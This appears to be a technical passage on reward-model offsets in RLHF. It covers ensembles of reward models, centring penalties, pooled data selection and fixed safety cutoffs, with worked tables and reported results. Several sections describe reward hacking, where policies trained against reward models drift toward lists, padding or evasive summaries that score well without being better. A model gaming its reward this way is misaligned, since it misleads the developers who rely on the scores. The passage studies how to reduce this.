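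The same problem arises when developers score a language model's response in parts. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* gives a separate reward to each segment of a response. Opening segments are often greetings and tend to score low, so subtracting one overall mean leaves them strongly negative. The number of segments also varies, so an error in the zero point adds up to more in responses with more segments. The method therefore estimates a separate mean and standard deviation for each position in the response.

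## Combining reward models trained for the same purpose: Google's ensemble experiments

Training a policy against a reward model makes responses that the model overrates more common, so scores rise while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. A common defence is to use an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores into one. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates will usually get lower scores from the others.

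An offset does not change the optimal policy when a single model supplies the scores. But in an ensemble, each member m has its own offset C_m(x), and differences between these offsets can change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pointed out this problem and tested four ways of combining scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation are the cautious choices because they give low scores to responses the members disagree about.

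### How offsets affect each rule

Suppose a prompt has two responses, a direct answer and a padded one. Members 2 and 3 score the direct answer higher, but member 1 scores padding too highly.

| | Direct answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Member 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Member 3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The next table shows which answer each rule prefers, first with these scores and then after adding two different sets of offsets to members 1, 2 and 3. The offsets don't change how well each member fits the training comparisons.

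| Rule | Original scores | Offsets of −3, 0 and 3 | Offsets of 0, 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Direct, 1.00 to 0.50 | Direct, 1.00 to 0.50 | Direct, 1.00 to 0.50 |
| Median | Direct, 1.00 to 0.00 | Direct, 1.00 to 0.00 | Padded, 1.50 to 0.50 |
| Minimum | Direct, 0.50 to 0.00 | Padded, −1.50 to −2.50 | Direct, −1.50 to −3.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Direct, 0.50 to −0.37 | Padded, −1.79 to −2.50 | Direct, −1.78 to −2.62 |

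The mean always prefers the direct answer, because offsets only add a constant to it.

When the offsets differ by more than the members' scores do, the member with the lowest offset supplies the minimum for every response, and the other members have no influence. In the middle column, that is member 1, which has the error. The median fails in the same way, except that it follows the member with the middle offset. Since offsets differ from prompt to prompt, an ensemble of five models can amount to one model for a question about tax law and a different one for a request for a poem.

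Subtracting the standard deviation mixes the offsets into the penalty for disagreement. For a response y, the variance across members is

Var(r_m(x,y)) + Var(C_m(x)) + 2·Cov(r_m(x,y), C_m(x))

The first term is the disagreement that the rule should penalise. The second is the same for every response, but the covariance varies. In the middle column, it is 1.5 for the direct answer and −2.25 for the padded one. When the offsets are large, the rule approximates a weighted sum of the members' scores, with lower weights for members with higher offsets. For offsets in the proportions −3, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.83, 0.33 and −0.17. Because member 3's weight is negative, raising its score for a response lowers the response's combined score.

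Unequal scales do affect the mean. If we triple member 1's scores, the padded answer wins 1.50 to 1.33, because member 1's one-point preference for padding becomes three points. This is why Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's scores before averaging them in 2017. Scale is probably a smaller problem than the offset when the members differ only in their random seeds, because changing the seed of the summarisation models described earlier changed their average score much more than it changed the spread of their scores.

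Averaging also changes the scale of the combined score. Suppose the variance of each member's scores within a prompt is S + I, where S is shared by all members and I is particular to each. The mean of n members has variance S + I/n, so its scores are less spread out than a single member's. At the same β, the ensemble therefore tends to keep the policy closer to the reference policy. A fair comparison has to measure reward at the same KL divergence, so Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies at several values of β.

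### A penalty on each pair

Their remedy is to pull the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. For a single comparison, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) + η · ( r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻) )²

where η is a small positive number, 0.01 in their experiments. The formula printed in *Helping or Herding?* has the wrong sign for this purpose. It adds the squared sum to the log-likelihood, which training maximises, and so would favour scores far from zero. The squared sum has to be subtracted from the log-likelihood or, as here, added to the loss.

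A pair with scores of 5.5 and 4.5 has a sum of 10, so the penalty is 1.0, about three times the comparison loss of 0.31. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same comparison loss but no penalty. The penalty depends only on the pair's midpoint, so unlike ChatGLM-RLHF's penalty on squared scores, it doesn't shrink the gap between the scores. In principle it constrains only what the comparisons leave undetermined, although in a real network changing one pair's midpoint can affect other scores.

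After training, a score of zero means roughly halfway between the two responses that the labeller compared. As with ChatGLM-RLHF's penalty, it doesn't mean that a response is acceptable. It also isn't the average score of the policy's own responses. Single summaries from Eisenstein and colleagues' starting policy averaged 0.60 to 0.79, depending on the size of the reward models.

In the example, centring each member's two scores on their midpoint gives the same result whatever the original offsets, and all four rules then rank the direct answer higher. But the cautious rules still depend on where the zero is. If every member gives the direct answer a score of zero, the padded answer scores 1, −1 and −1.5, and the minimum ranks the direct answer higher, by 0 to −1.5. If every member gives the padded answer a score of zero instead, the direct answer scores −1, 1 and 1.5, and the minimum ranks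 the padded answer higher, by 0 to −1. A minimum therefore favours whichever response defines the zero. The penalty replaces an accidental zero with a consistent one, but using the midpoint is still a convention.

Hugging Face's TRL library offers this penalty as an option. The *TRL documentation* credits it to Eisenstein and colleagues and gives an example with a coefficient of 0.01. The option is off by default, so a developer who trains several reward models in TRL with default settings and takes the minimum of their scores will be combining uncentred scores. EasyDeL, another training library, has an option with the same name and a default of 0.1.

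### A penalty on each batch

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to a whole batch of training pairs. It adds the square of the batch's average score to the loss, with a small weight. A batch of two prompts whose pairs have midpoints of 5 and −5 incurs no penalty, although the prompts' offsets may be ten points apart.

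The penalty still has a weak effect on individual prompts. If a batch contains B randomly chosen pairs, the expected square of its average score is

μ² + Var(m)/B

where μ is the overall average of the midpoints and Var(m) is their variance. With 64 pairs in a batch, the pull on differences between prompts is 64 times weaker than the pull on the overall average. The batch penalty therefore does little to make the members of an ensemble comparable prompt by prompt.

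Hong and colleagues instead aimed to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar prompts and responses. A reward model computes its score from an internal vector, and they attribute overfitting to growing variation in the lengths of these vectors. They argue that their penalty counteracts this by pushing hardest on extreme scores, and they support the argument with a gradient proportional to each response's own score. But differentiating the penalty gives the same gradient for every score in the batch, the batch average divided by the batch size B, so extreme scores are pushed no harder than others. They did measure less variation in vector length with the penalty, but the formula doesn't explain why.

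Their largest test used reward models with eight billion parameters and RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs sorted by difficulty.

| Weight of the batch penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

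The penalty raised accuracy by about eight points on hard pairs and lowered it by six and a half on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The model in the first row is another team's published checkpoint, but the model trained with the smallest penalty scored nearly the same, which suggests that the comparison is fair. Offsets can't affect accuracy on pairs, so the penalty must have changed what the network learned about differences between responses to the same prompt. Hong and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the penalised reward model led to responses 40% shorter and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot responses automatically.

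### Twenty-five models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much it matters where the differences between ensemble members come from. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining data each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five copies, and a fine-tuning ensemble combines the five reward models from a single copy.

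Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons and the pairwise penalty. The third task, writing factually consistent summaries of news articles, used labels on individual texts, so its reward models had no arbitrary offsets and needed no penalty.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest summarisation models, for example, had an average accuracy of 71.4% on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining copies and 57% if they came from the same one. The models' offsets did not affect these choices, because each model ranked responses to a single prompt.

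The disagreement also shows how much a model's scores overstate the gain from its own selections. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its scores rose by an average of 2.21 points over its average for a single sample. Models from other pretraining copies scored the same choices only 1.68 points above their own single-sample average. Offsets cancel from both figures because each is a difference between averages over the same prompts.

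Eisenstein and colleagues judged the ensembles with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. Each ensemble selected one response from 64 summaries or 32 assistant responses. The table shows how often the larger model scored the selected response higher than an ordinary sample from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Assistant, largest models |
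|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble did better than a single model, and pretraining ensembles did better than fine-tuning ensembles that used the same rule. The mean was the best rule for the largest models, while the cautious rules had a small advantage in summarisation with the smallest ones. Developers who can't centre their reward models therefore lose little performance by using the mean, the only one of the four rules that doesn't need centring. The experiments don't show how much offsets would have harmed the other three rules, because every ensemble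 was trained with the penalty.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n selection, and the ensembles made a larger difference to its results. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, lowering the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 when the reward came from a single model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when it came from the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The ensemble's drop was still reward hacking, since a weaker KL penalty should have allowed a better policy, but the hacking was much milder. At β = 0.3, where the policy stayed close to its starting point, a single large reward model and a pretraining ensemble of large models both reached 0.76.

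The evaluator's scores may have been too high, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to judge. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, to compare the responses. Its ratings also favored ensembles but revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### What averaging cannot remove

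Some errors survived because all the reward models in the ensemble made them. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half after training against a pretraining ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the factuality task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to contradict. Centring the scores cannot help with these errors, because the errors concern differences between responses to the same prompt.

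In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive what a mean ensemble converges to. They treat each member as a random draw from all the reward models that a training procedure could produce. As the number of members n grows, the ensemble's optimal policy approaches the quality of the optimal policy for the average of all these possible models. The bound on the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 5 members to 20 halves the bound. If the average model is correct, the ensemble's policy approaches the quality of the best one available at that β. But if every member tends to overrate lists, the average does too, and a larger ensemble only reproduces this error more exactly.

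Offsets don't affect the tighter bound that their proof reaches first, because it uses the variance of the difference between two rewards within a prompt, where offsets cancel. Offsets seem to matter in the theorem itself only because its looser bound uses the average squared difference, which any offset increases. The result covers only the mean and assumes that training reaches the optimal policy. They tested other parts of their theory experimentally, but not the part on ensembles.

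Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe an offset that does not cancel. Suppose some responses to a prompt help the user and others refuse, and labellers never compare a helpful response with a refusal. Adding 1 to the score of every helpful response and subtracting 1 from the score of every refusal changes no score difference between responses that were compared. But if a helpful response and a refusal are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy at β = 1 now gives the helpful one 88% probability instead of 50%. The same gap can arise when labellers never compare answers that show their reasoning with answers that don't.

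Averaging helps with this gap only if the ensemble members err in different directions. The pairwise penalty removes the freedom by pulling the midpoint of every pair towards zero, which assumes that a typical helpful response is as good as a typical refusal. This could be badly wrong for a dangerous request, where every refusal may be better than every response that complies. Only comparisons between the two groups, or ratings of single responses, could provide the missing information.

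### Offsets in measures of uncertainty

Some newer systems report the members' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, instead of only using it to lower a score. Developers can then ask people to label the most uncertain pairs or make a policy avoid uncertain rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several such systems. Its basic ensemble consists of 20 small networks that take the same internal vector from one language model as input. The reward is the mean of their scores, and its uncertainty is shown by an interval of two standard deviations on either side. A preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

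Different offsets widen both intervals even when all the members agree on which response is better and by how much. *RewardUQ* therefore applies the pairwise penalty to each small network and describes centring as a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, the settings selected in its search omitted centring for three of the ten language models it started from and used a coefficient of 0.01 for the other seven.

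Centring doesn't completely remove the effect of offsets on the measure, because the penalty works only approximately and only on training pairs. A safer measure is the standard deviation, across members, of the score difference between the two responses. In the example with three members, these differences are −1, 1 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.32 whatever the offsets. Adding offsets of −3, 0 and 3 to the members' scores raises the sum of the two responses' separate standard deviations from 1.37 to 5.79.

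A Bayesian method in the same comparison has a related problem. It fits one linear function to the language model's internal vector and calculates how precisely the data determine the function's weights. The data enter this calculation only as differences between the vectors of chosen and rejected responses. Any component of the vector that depends only on the prompt cancels in these differences, so more comparisons cannot reduce the uncertainty about that component's weight. But the method reports uncertainty for single responses, whose vectors include this component, so the reported figure combines uncertainty about the response with permanent uncertainty about the offset. Applying the same formula to the difference between two responses' vectors would remove the offset's share.

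The remaining method uses DPO and creates variants by randomly switching off parts of the network's final internal vector. Without the term β log Z(x), its reward formula gives DPO's implicit reward, which has no arbitrary offset. The disagreement between variants then has no arbitrary offset either, but for a single response it still depends on where DPO sets the zero. If some variants make other responses to the prompt more likely, their scores for that response fall, even when they agree with the other variants about every pair that labellers compared.

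## Choosing the best responses across many prompts: the Poolwise tests

Best-of-n selection ranks responses to one prompt at a time, with or without an ensemble. Developers who use a reward model to choose training data often rank responses to thousands of prompts in one list and keep the top share. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter of this kind. Meta kept a training sample as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quartile or if a Llama model gave it the maximum rating. The two signals often disagreed.

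Offsets don't cancel in this pooled selection, so a prompt with a high offset gets more of its responses kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to measure how good such selections are. In the reward models they tested, removing the prompt-level part of the scores usually made the selection worse, even for models whose training had left that part arbitrary.

### Accuracy within prompts

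Suppose an arithmetic question has two responses that people rate 4 and 3, a tax question has two that people rate 1 and 0, and a developer wants the best two of the four. If the developer uses a reward model that orders both pairs correctly but has a large positive offset on the tax question, they will keep the responses rated 1 and 0. With a model that orders both pairs wrongly but scores the arithmetic responses higher than the tax responses, they will keep those rated 4 and 3.

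The first model has a pair accuracy of 100% but makes the worst possible selection, while the second has an accuracy of 0% and makes the best one. Benchmarks such as RewardBench compare responses to the same prompt, so the first model would score far higher on them. Real reward models are much less extreme, and experiments are needed to measure how well their accuracy within prompts predicts the quality of a pooled selection.

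### How Poolwise measures a selection

Poolwise starts with a pool of responses, each with a reward-model score and a quality label from another source. It keeps the highest-scoring responses, a fixed share of the pool, and reports their average label. It also reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The main pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, taken from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% of the 1,512 responses leaves 454. A random selection has an average rating of 2.83, and choosing the highest-rated responses gives 3.73.

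When a change to the scores replaces one kept set with another of the same size, the change in average quality is

share of the kept set exchanged × (average label of responses that enter − average label of responses that leave)

If half of the kept responses change, and the new ones average 2.65 where the old ones averaged 3.31, the average falls by 0.33.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also divide a model's shortfall from the best possible selection into two parts. The allocation headroom is how much the selection could improve if the model's ranking within each prompt stayed the same but someone who knew the ratings decided how many responses to take from each prompt. The ordering headroom is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from ranking responses wrongly within prompts. An offset can change only the allocation headroom.

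For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on pairwise choices, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.27. Better allocation could have raised this to 3.70, and correct ordering would have added less than 0.04. For the other five models in the main test, better allocation could have added 0.36 to 0.48, and correct ordering 0.04 to 0.06. No scorer could match the ideal selection, because each rating came from one person and the ideal selection benefits from ratings that happened to be generous. Even so, these models lost far more by taking responses from the wrong prompts than by ranking responses wrongly within a prompt.

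### Subtracting a reference mean

Centering the scores removed the arbitrary offsets but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference responses with two small language models, scored them with the reward model, and subtracted their mean score from each candidate's score. This preserves every ranking within a prompt.

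| Reward model | Training data | Average rating, raw scores | Change after centering | Share exchanged | Responses that entered | Responses that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
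| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The 95% intervals for all six changes lie below zero. Centering removed about three quarters of the first model's advantage over random selection and about a seventh of the last model's. The newly selected responses were about as good as the average response in the pool.

This happens because a reference mean reflects how well the small models answered the prompt, as well as the offset. Suppose a good answer to an easy question scores 5 and the references average 5, while a mediocre answer to a hard question scores 2 and the references average 1. After centering, the good answer scores 0 and the mediocre one scores 1. A centered score measures how much a response improves on what the small models would have written, rather than how good it is. In the HelpSteer test, the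 third of prompts with the highest-rated candidates lost 29 to 102 places in the selection, while the third with the lowest-rated candidates gained 28 to 91.

Noise in the reference means explains little of the loss. In a separate run, using one reference response instead of twelve increased the loss by at most 0.06 points. The choice of generator mattered somewhat. With six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses were 0.02 to 0.26 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only part of the reference mean, choosing the fraction on half the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in eleven of the twelve cases and one tenth in the other.

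They repeated the experiment with two other kinds of quality label. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed formatting instructions, centering lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On RoSE, which measures how much of the important content a news summary includes, centering lowered the average score for five of the six models, though only four of these drops were clearly different from zero.

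Scorers built in other ways lost quality too. WildReward-8B, which was trained on signs of user satisfaction to make its scores comparable across prompts, lost 0.17 points on HelpSteer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, asked to rate each response directly, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

### Why a free offset carries information

The three pairwise models lost at least as much as the rating-trained ones, which seems paradoxical. Their training loss would have been just as low with random offsets, so training did not require the offsets to track quality.

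The likely explanation is that a network computes all its scores with the same weights and has no separate parameter for each prompt's offset. It learns from comparisons to give higher scores to responses that address the question or get the facts right, so when all four responses to a prompt do this, all four get high scores. This fits the suggestion by Hasanaliyev and colleagues that pretrained networks tend towards one common scale. The loss permits arbitrary offsets, but to produce them a network would have to learn something extra about each prompt that didn't help it predict choices.

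Several measurements support this account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between prompts' average scores and their average human ratings on HelpSteer. Part of this comes from using the same responses for both averages. When they took the scores from two responses and the ratings from the other two, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models' scores contained much of the prompt-level information that the ratings could reveal.

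This information depends on the prompt as well as the response's text. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15 when one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond", replaced every prompt. The models had also learned to score a response lower when it doesn't belong to its prompt. For the three pairwise models, pairing a HelpSteer2 response with a random other prompt lowered its score by an average of 1.1 to 3.6 standard deviations, even though each training comparison was between two responses to the same prompt.

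The prompt-level part of the scores can even be more useful than the part that comparisons determine. In one test, a predictor that gave all four responses to a prompt the same value selected responses with average ratings of 3.05 and 3.15 for the two Skywork models, compared with 2.94 and 2.95 for a predictor that used only centered scores. For the other four models, the centered scores did better.

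Useful offsets can still be inaccurate. For the eighteen scorers tested on HelpSteer, 45% to 65% of the variance in scores was between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings. Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this difference, and correcting for it raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators. On HelpSteer2, where the human share is about zero, the three rating-trained models had shares of 34% to 57% and the two Claude judges had 46% and 50%, so the excess isn't limited to pairwise-trained models.

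Part of the excess is linked to prompt length. In a test on single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all seventeen released scorers gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be chance. Pooled selection using these scores would therefore choose too few responses to long prompts.

In principle, a developer could keep the useful part of the offset and remove the rest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted several formulas that weighted the centered score and the reference mean separately, and tested them on held-out prompts. None clearly improved on the raw scores. The largest gain was 0.02 points, with an interval that included zero.

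### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

Centering changes the scores of finished models. To test what happens when training itself supplies information about a prompt's level, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained networks to reproduce human ratings. For a prompt with several rated responses, the average squared error divides into two parts:

average of (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here eⱼ is the error on response j, ē is the average error, r̄ is the network's average score and h̄ is the average rating. Adding an offset changes only the second part of the loss. One group of networks was trained on the full loss. Another was trained with the average rating of a different prompt in place of h̄. A third was trained without the second part, which left the offset as unconstrained as it is in pairwise training.

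The Poolwise tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with five random seeds for each condition and tested on 1,123 other prompts. All three conditions used the same settings and data order. Random selection from the test pool gives an average rating of 2.85.

| Model size | Average rating used in training | Average rating of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts |
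|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The networks with correct averages selected better responses than both alternatives in every matched pair of seeds. The networks trained without the second part of the loss had the highest accuracy within prompts at both sizes, so a developer who relied on that measure would have chosen a worse model for filtering data. Even without direct information about a prompt's level, those networks still selected responses 0.35 to 0.38 points better than random ones, about three quarters of the gain from the full loss.

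A second experiment used 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and added networks trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, these networks had an accuracy within prompts of 66.8%, compared with 68.1% for networks trained on the ratings with correct averages, a difference small enough to be chance. When each network chose the best of four responses to a prompt, the average ratings of the chosen responses differed by only 0.02 points, but in pooled selection they differed by 0.18. The two kinds of network differ in more than the offset, since ratings also record how much better one response is than another. But the gap was much larger in pooled selection, which suggests that it came mostly from the prompt-level part of the score.

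Among existing reward models, accuracy within prompts was a better guide than these examples might suggest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose from nine scorers using half of the HelpSteer prompts, once by accuracy and once by the quality of the pooled selection. They tested the choices on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Choosing by selected quality gave an average gain of 0.04 points, but the two rules picked different models in only one of the two runs, so the gain depends on a single disagreement. It disappeared when they dropped the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts contribute nothing to pair accuracy but can matter a great deal in a pooled selection.

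### Moving a cutoff to another dataset

Keeping the top 30% requires the whole pool. A developer who receives responses one at a time might instead find the score that 30% of an earlier pool exceeded and use it as a cutoff. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set such a cutoff on half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the cutoff kept 26% to 35% of responses. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, and 32% to 33% for the sixth.

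Another possible reason, besides shifted offsets, is that HelpSteer2 contains more good responses. The accepted responses did have average ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, about the same as on HelpSteer, but the share rated below 2 rose from at most 3% to between 3% and 9%. Different annotators rated the two datasets under different rules, so the experiment cannot show whether better responses or higher offsets were responsible. In either case, a developer who expected the cutoff to keep 30% would have had a very different amount of data.

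### Agreement across the pool and choices within a prompt

The opposite mistake is to test a scorer across the whole pool and then use it to choose among responses to one prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response with the highest GPT-5 score for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

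The overall correlation is high because most of the variance lies between prompts, 74% of it for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores. A correlation across the pool is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

overall = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within

The weights are about 0.77 and 0.22. The correlation within prompts therefore contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47, and GPT-5 would have reached 0.41 even if it could not choose between responses to the same prompt.

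Ties made the choices worse. GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores and gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, the share of the possible improvement that its choices achieved rose from 21% to 61% on the same 7,000 pairs. But direct comparisons did worse than single scores in a stricter test with four responses and a limited token budget. Adjusting the scores with an increasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but hardly changed their choices, because such a function cannot reverse the order of responses to the same prompt.

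Landesberg did not test GPT-5 as a filter for pooled data, so these results don't show that it is a poor one. Developers need to test the kind of selection they intend to make, because a scorer can be useful for one task and weak at the other.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their linear predictors, one for each of five language models, to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for the computation each model requires. All five predictions for a prompt contain the same offset, so it cancels when they are compared. The cancellation is exact even where the predictors estimate the offset badly, provided that they use the same training prompts and settings, because they are linear in the scores they are fitted to. The scale does matter, since it determines how much reward the system gives up to save a unit of computation.

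This routing gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than using one model for everything or choosing at random. For two of the three reward models, it also did better than picking the best model for each category of prompt, such as coding or mathematics. Its success therefore comes from real differences between the language models' responses. The accuracy of the predictions is weaker evidence of such differences, since a predictor can get much of its accuracy from the offset. The predictors also explained less of the variance for InternLM-RM (only 22% to 44%) than for OpenAssistant-RM.

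### Whether better selections produce better models

A higher average rating is useful only if it leads to a better model after training. *ToolRM* (2025) found such an improvement for models that call software tools. Training on all 16,000 samples raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 61.0%. Training on the half with the highest reward-model scores raised it to 62.5%, while a random half did worse than the full set. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared subsets of equal size and found that reward-model filtering was much better than random sampling for some datasets but made less difference for others.

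The level of quality can matter even when the training loss doesn't include it. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on three groups of response pairs. The chosen response scored at least 8 on a 0-to-9 scale in the first group, 7 in the second, and 6 or less in the third. The gaps between chosen and rejected responses were distributed the same way in each group. DPO's loss depends only on which response won, but training on the high-scoring pairs produced results 9.35 points better on average than training on the low-scoring ones.

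That figure compares the two extremes. When He and colleagues added the preference for high scores to a procedure that already selected pairs with moderate gaps, the average rose from 42.60 to 43.96. The scores also came from a language model that rated each response separately, so an 8 was meant to indicate a good response for any prompt. If the same rule used scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model, the pairs it selected would depend on the model's offsets.

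None of these experiments compares raw scores with centered ones, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did so in a preliminary test. They used each kind of score to keep 30% of a pool of training data, and the two selections shared fewer than half of their examples. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Two larger language models, used as judges, found no difference between the results.

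This test had little chance of finding one. The trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had hardly changed them in the judges' view. The judges were also unreliable. One gave the same verdict after the two responses swapped places on at most 27% of prompts, and the other on at most 12%. The test leaves open whether the better-rated selection would produce a better model.

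Raw scores favour prompts that already have good answers, while centering favours responses that beat the small reference models, often on harder prompts. A model may learn more from those harder prompts, even if their responses have lower ratings. Poolwise measures the average rating of the selected responses. A developer who wants a particular mix of subjects or difficulty would have to set a quota for each kind of prompt.

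## Fixed safety cutoffs: Llama 2 and Safe RLHF

Pooled selection compares responses with one another. A safety filter that withholds every response scoring below a cutoff t compares each response with a constant instead, so the offset doesn't cancel. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's safety u(x,y), measured on one scale for all prompts, and the offset C(x). The filter then withholds a response when

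u(x,y) < t − C(x)

Every prompt has its own effective cutoff, and the developer doesn't know what it is.

Suppose a safety reward model is trained only on comparisons and has a cutoff of 0. One user asks how to close a frozen program, and another asks how to secretly read a partner's messages.

| Response | Original score | Score with offsets of −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen program: clear instructions | 2.0 | −1.0 |
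| Frozen program: instructions that don't mention unsaved work | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Partner's messages: refusal | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Partner's messages: working instructions | −2.0 | 1.0 |

On the original scores, the filter withholds only the spying instructions. With the offsets, it withholds the two harmless answers and lets the spying instructions through. No other cutoff would fix this, because it would have to be at most −1 to pass the clear instructions and above 1 to stop the spying ones. The comparisons fit both columns equally well.

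In 2023, Meta and a group at Peking University each trained a safety model on both comparisons and labels for single responses. Meta tuned a cutoff after training, while the Peking University group built the boundary between safe and unsafe responses into the loss and used it in a constraint.

### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta released the Llama 2-Chat models in July 2023. Their technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because it can be hard to train one model for both. For the safety model, annotators chose the safer of two responses and also recorded whether each was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In this combined 82% of pairs, the choice alone doesn't show whether the responses were safe.

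During reinforcement learning, Meta switched between the two models. Let R_s and R_h be the safety and helpfulness scores after the logistic function has squeezed them between 0 and 1. The reward was

R_s, if the prompt had a safety tag or R_s was below 0.15

R_h, otherwise

The tag marked prompts that might draw unsafe responses. Every response to those prompts received its safety score as its reward, so offsets cancelled in training as usual, and the cutoff affected only untagged prompts.

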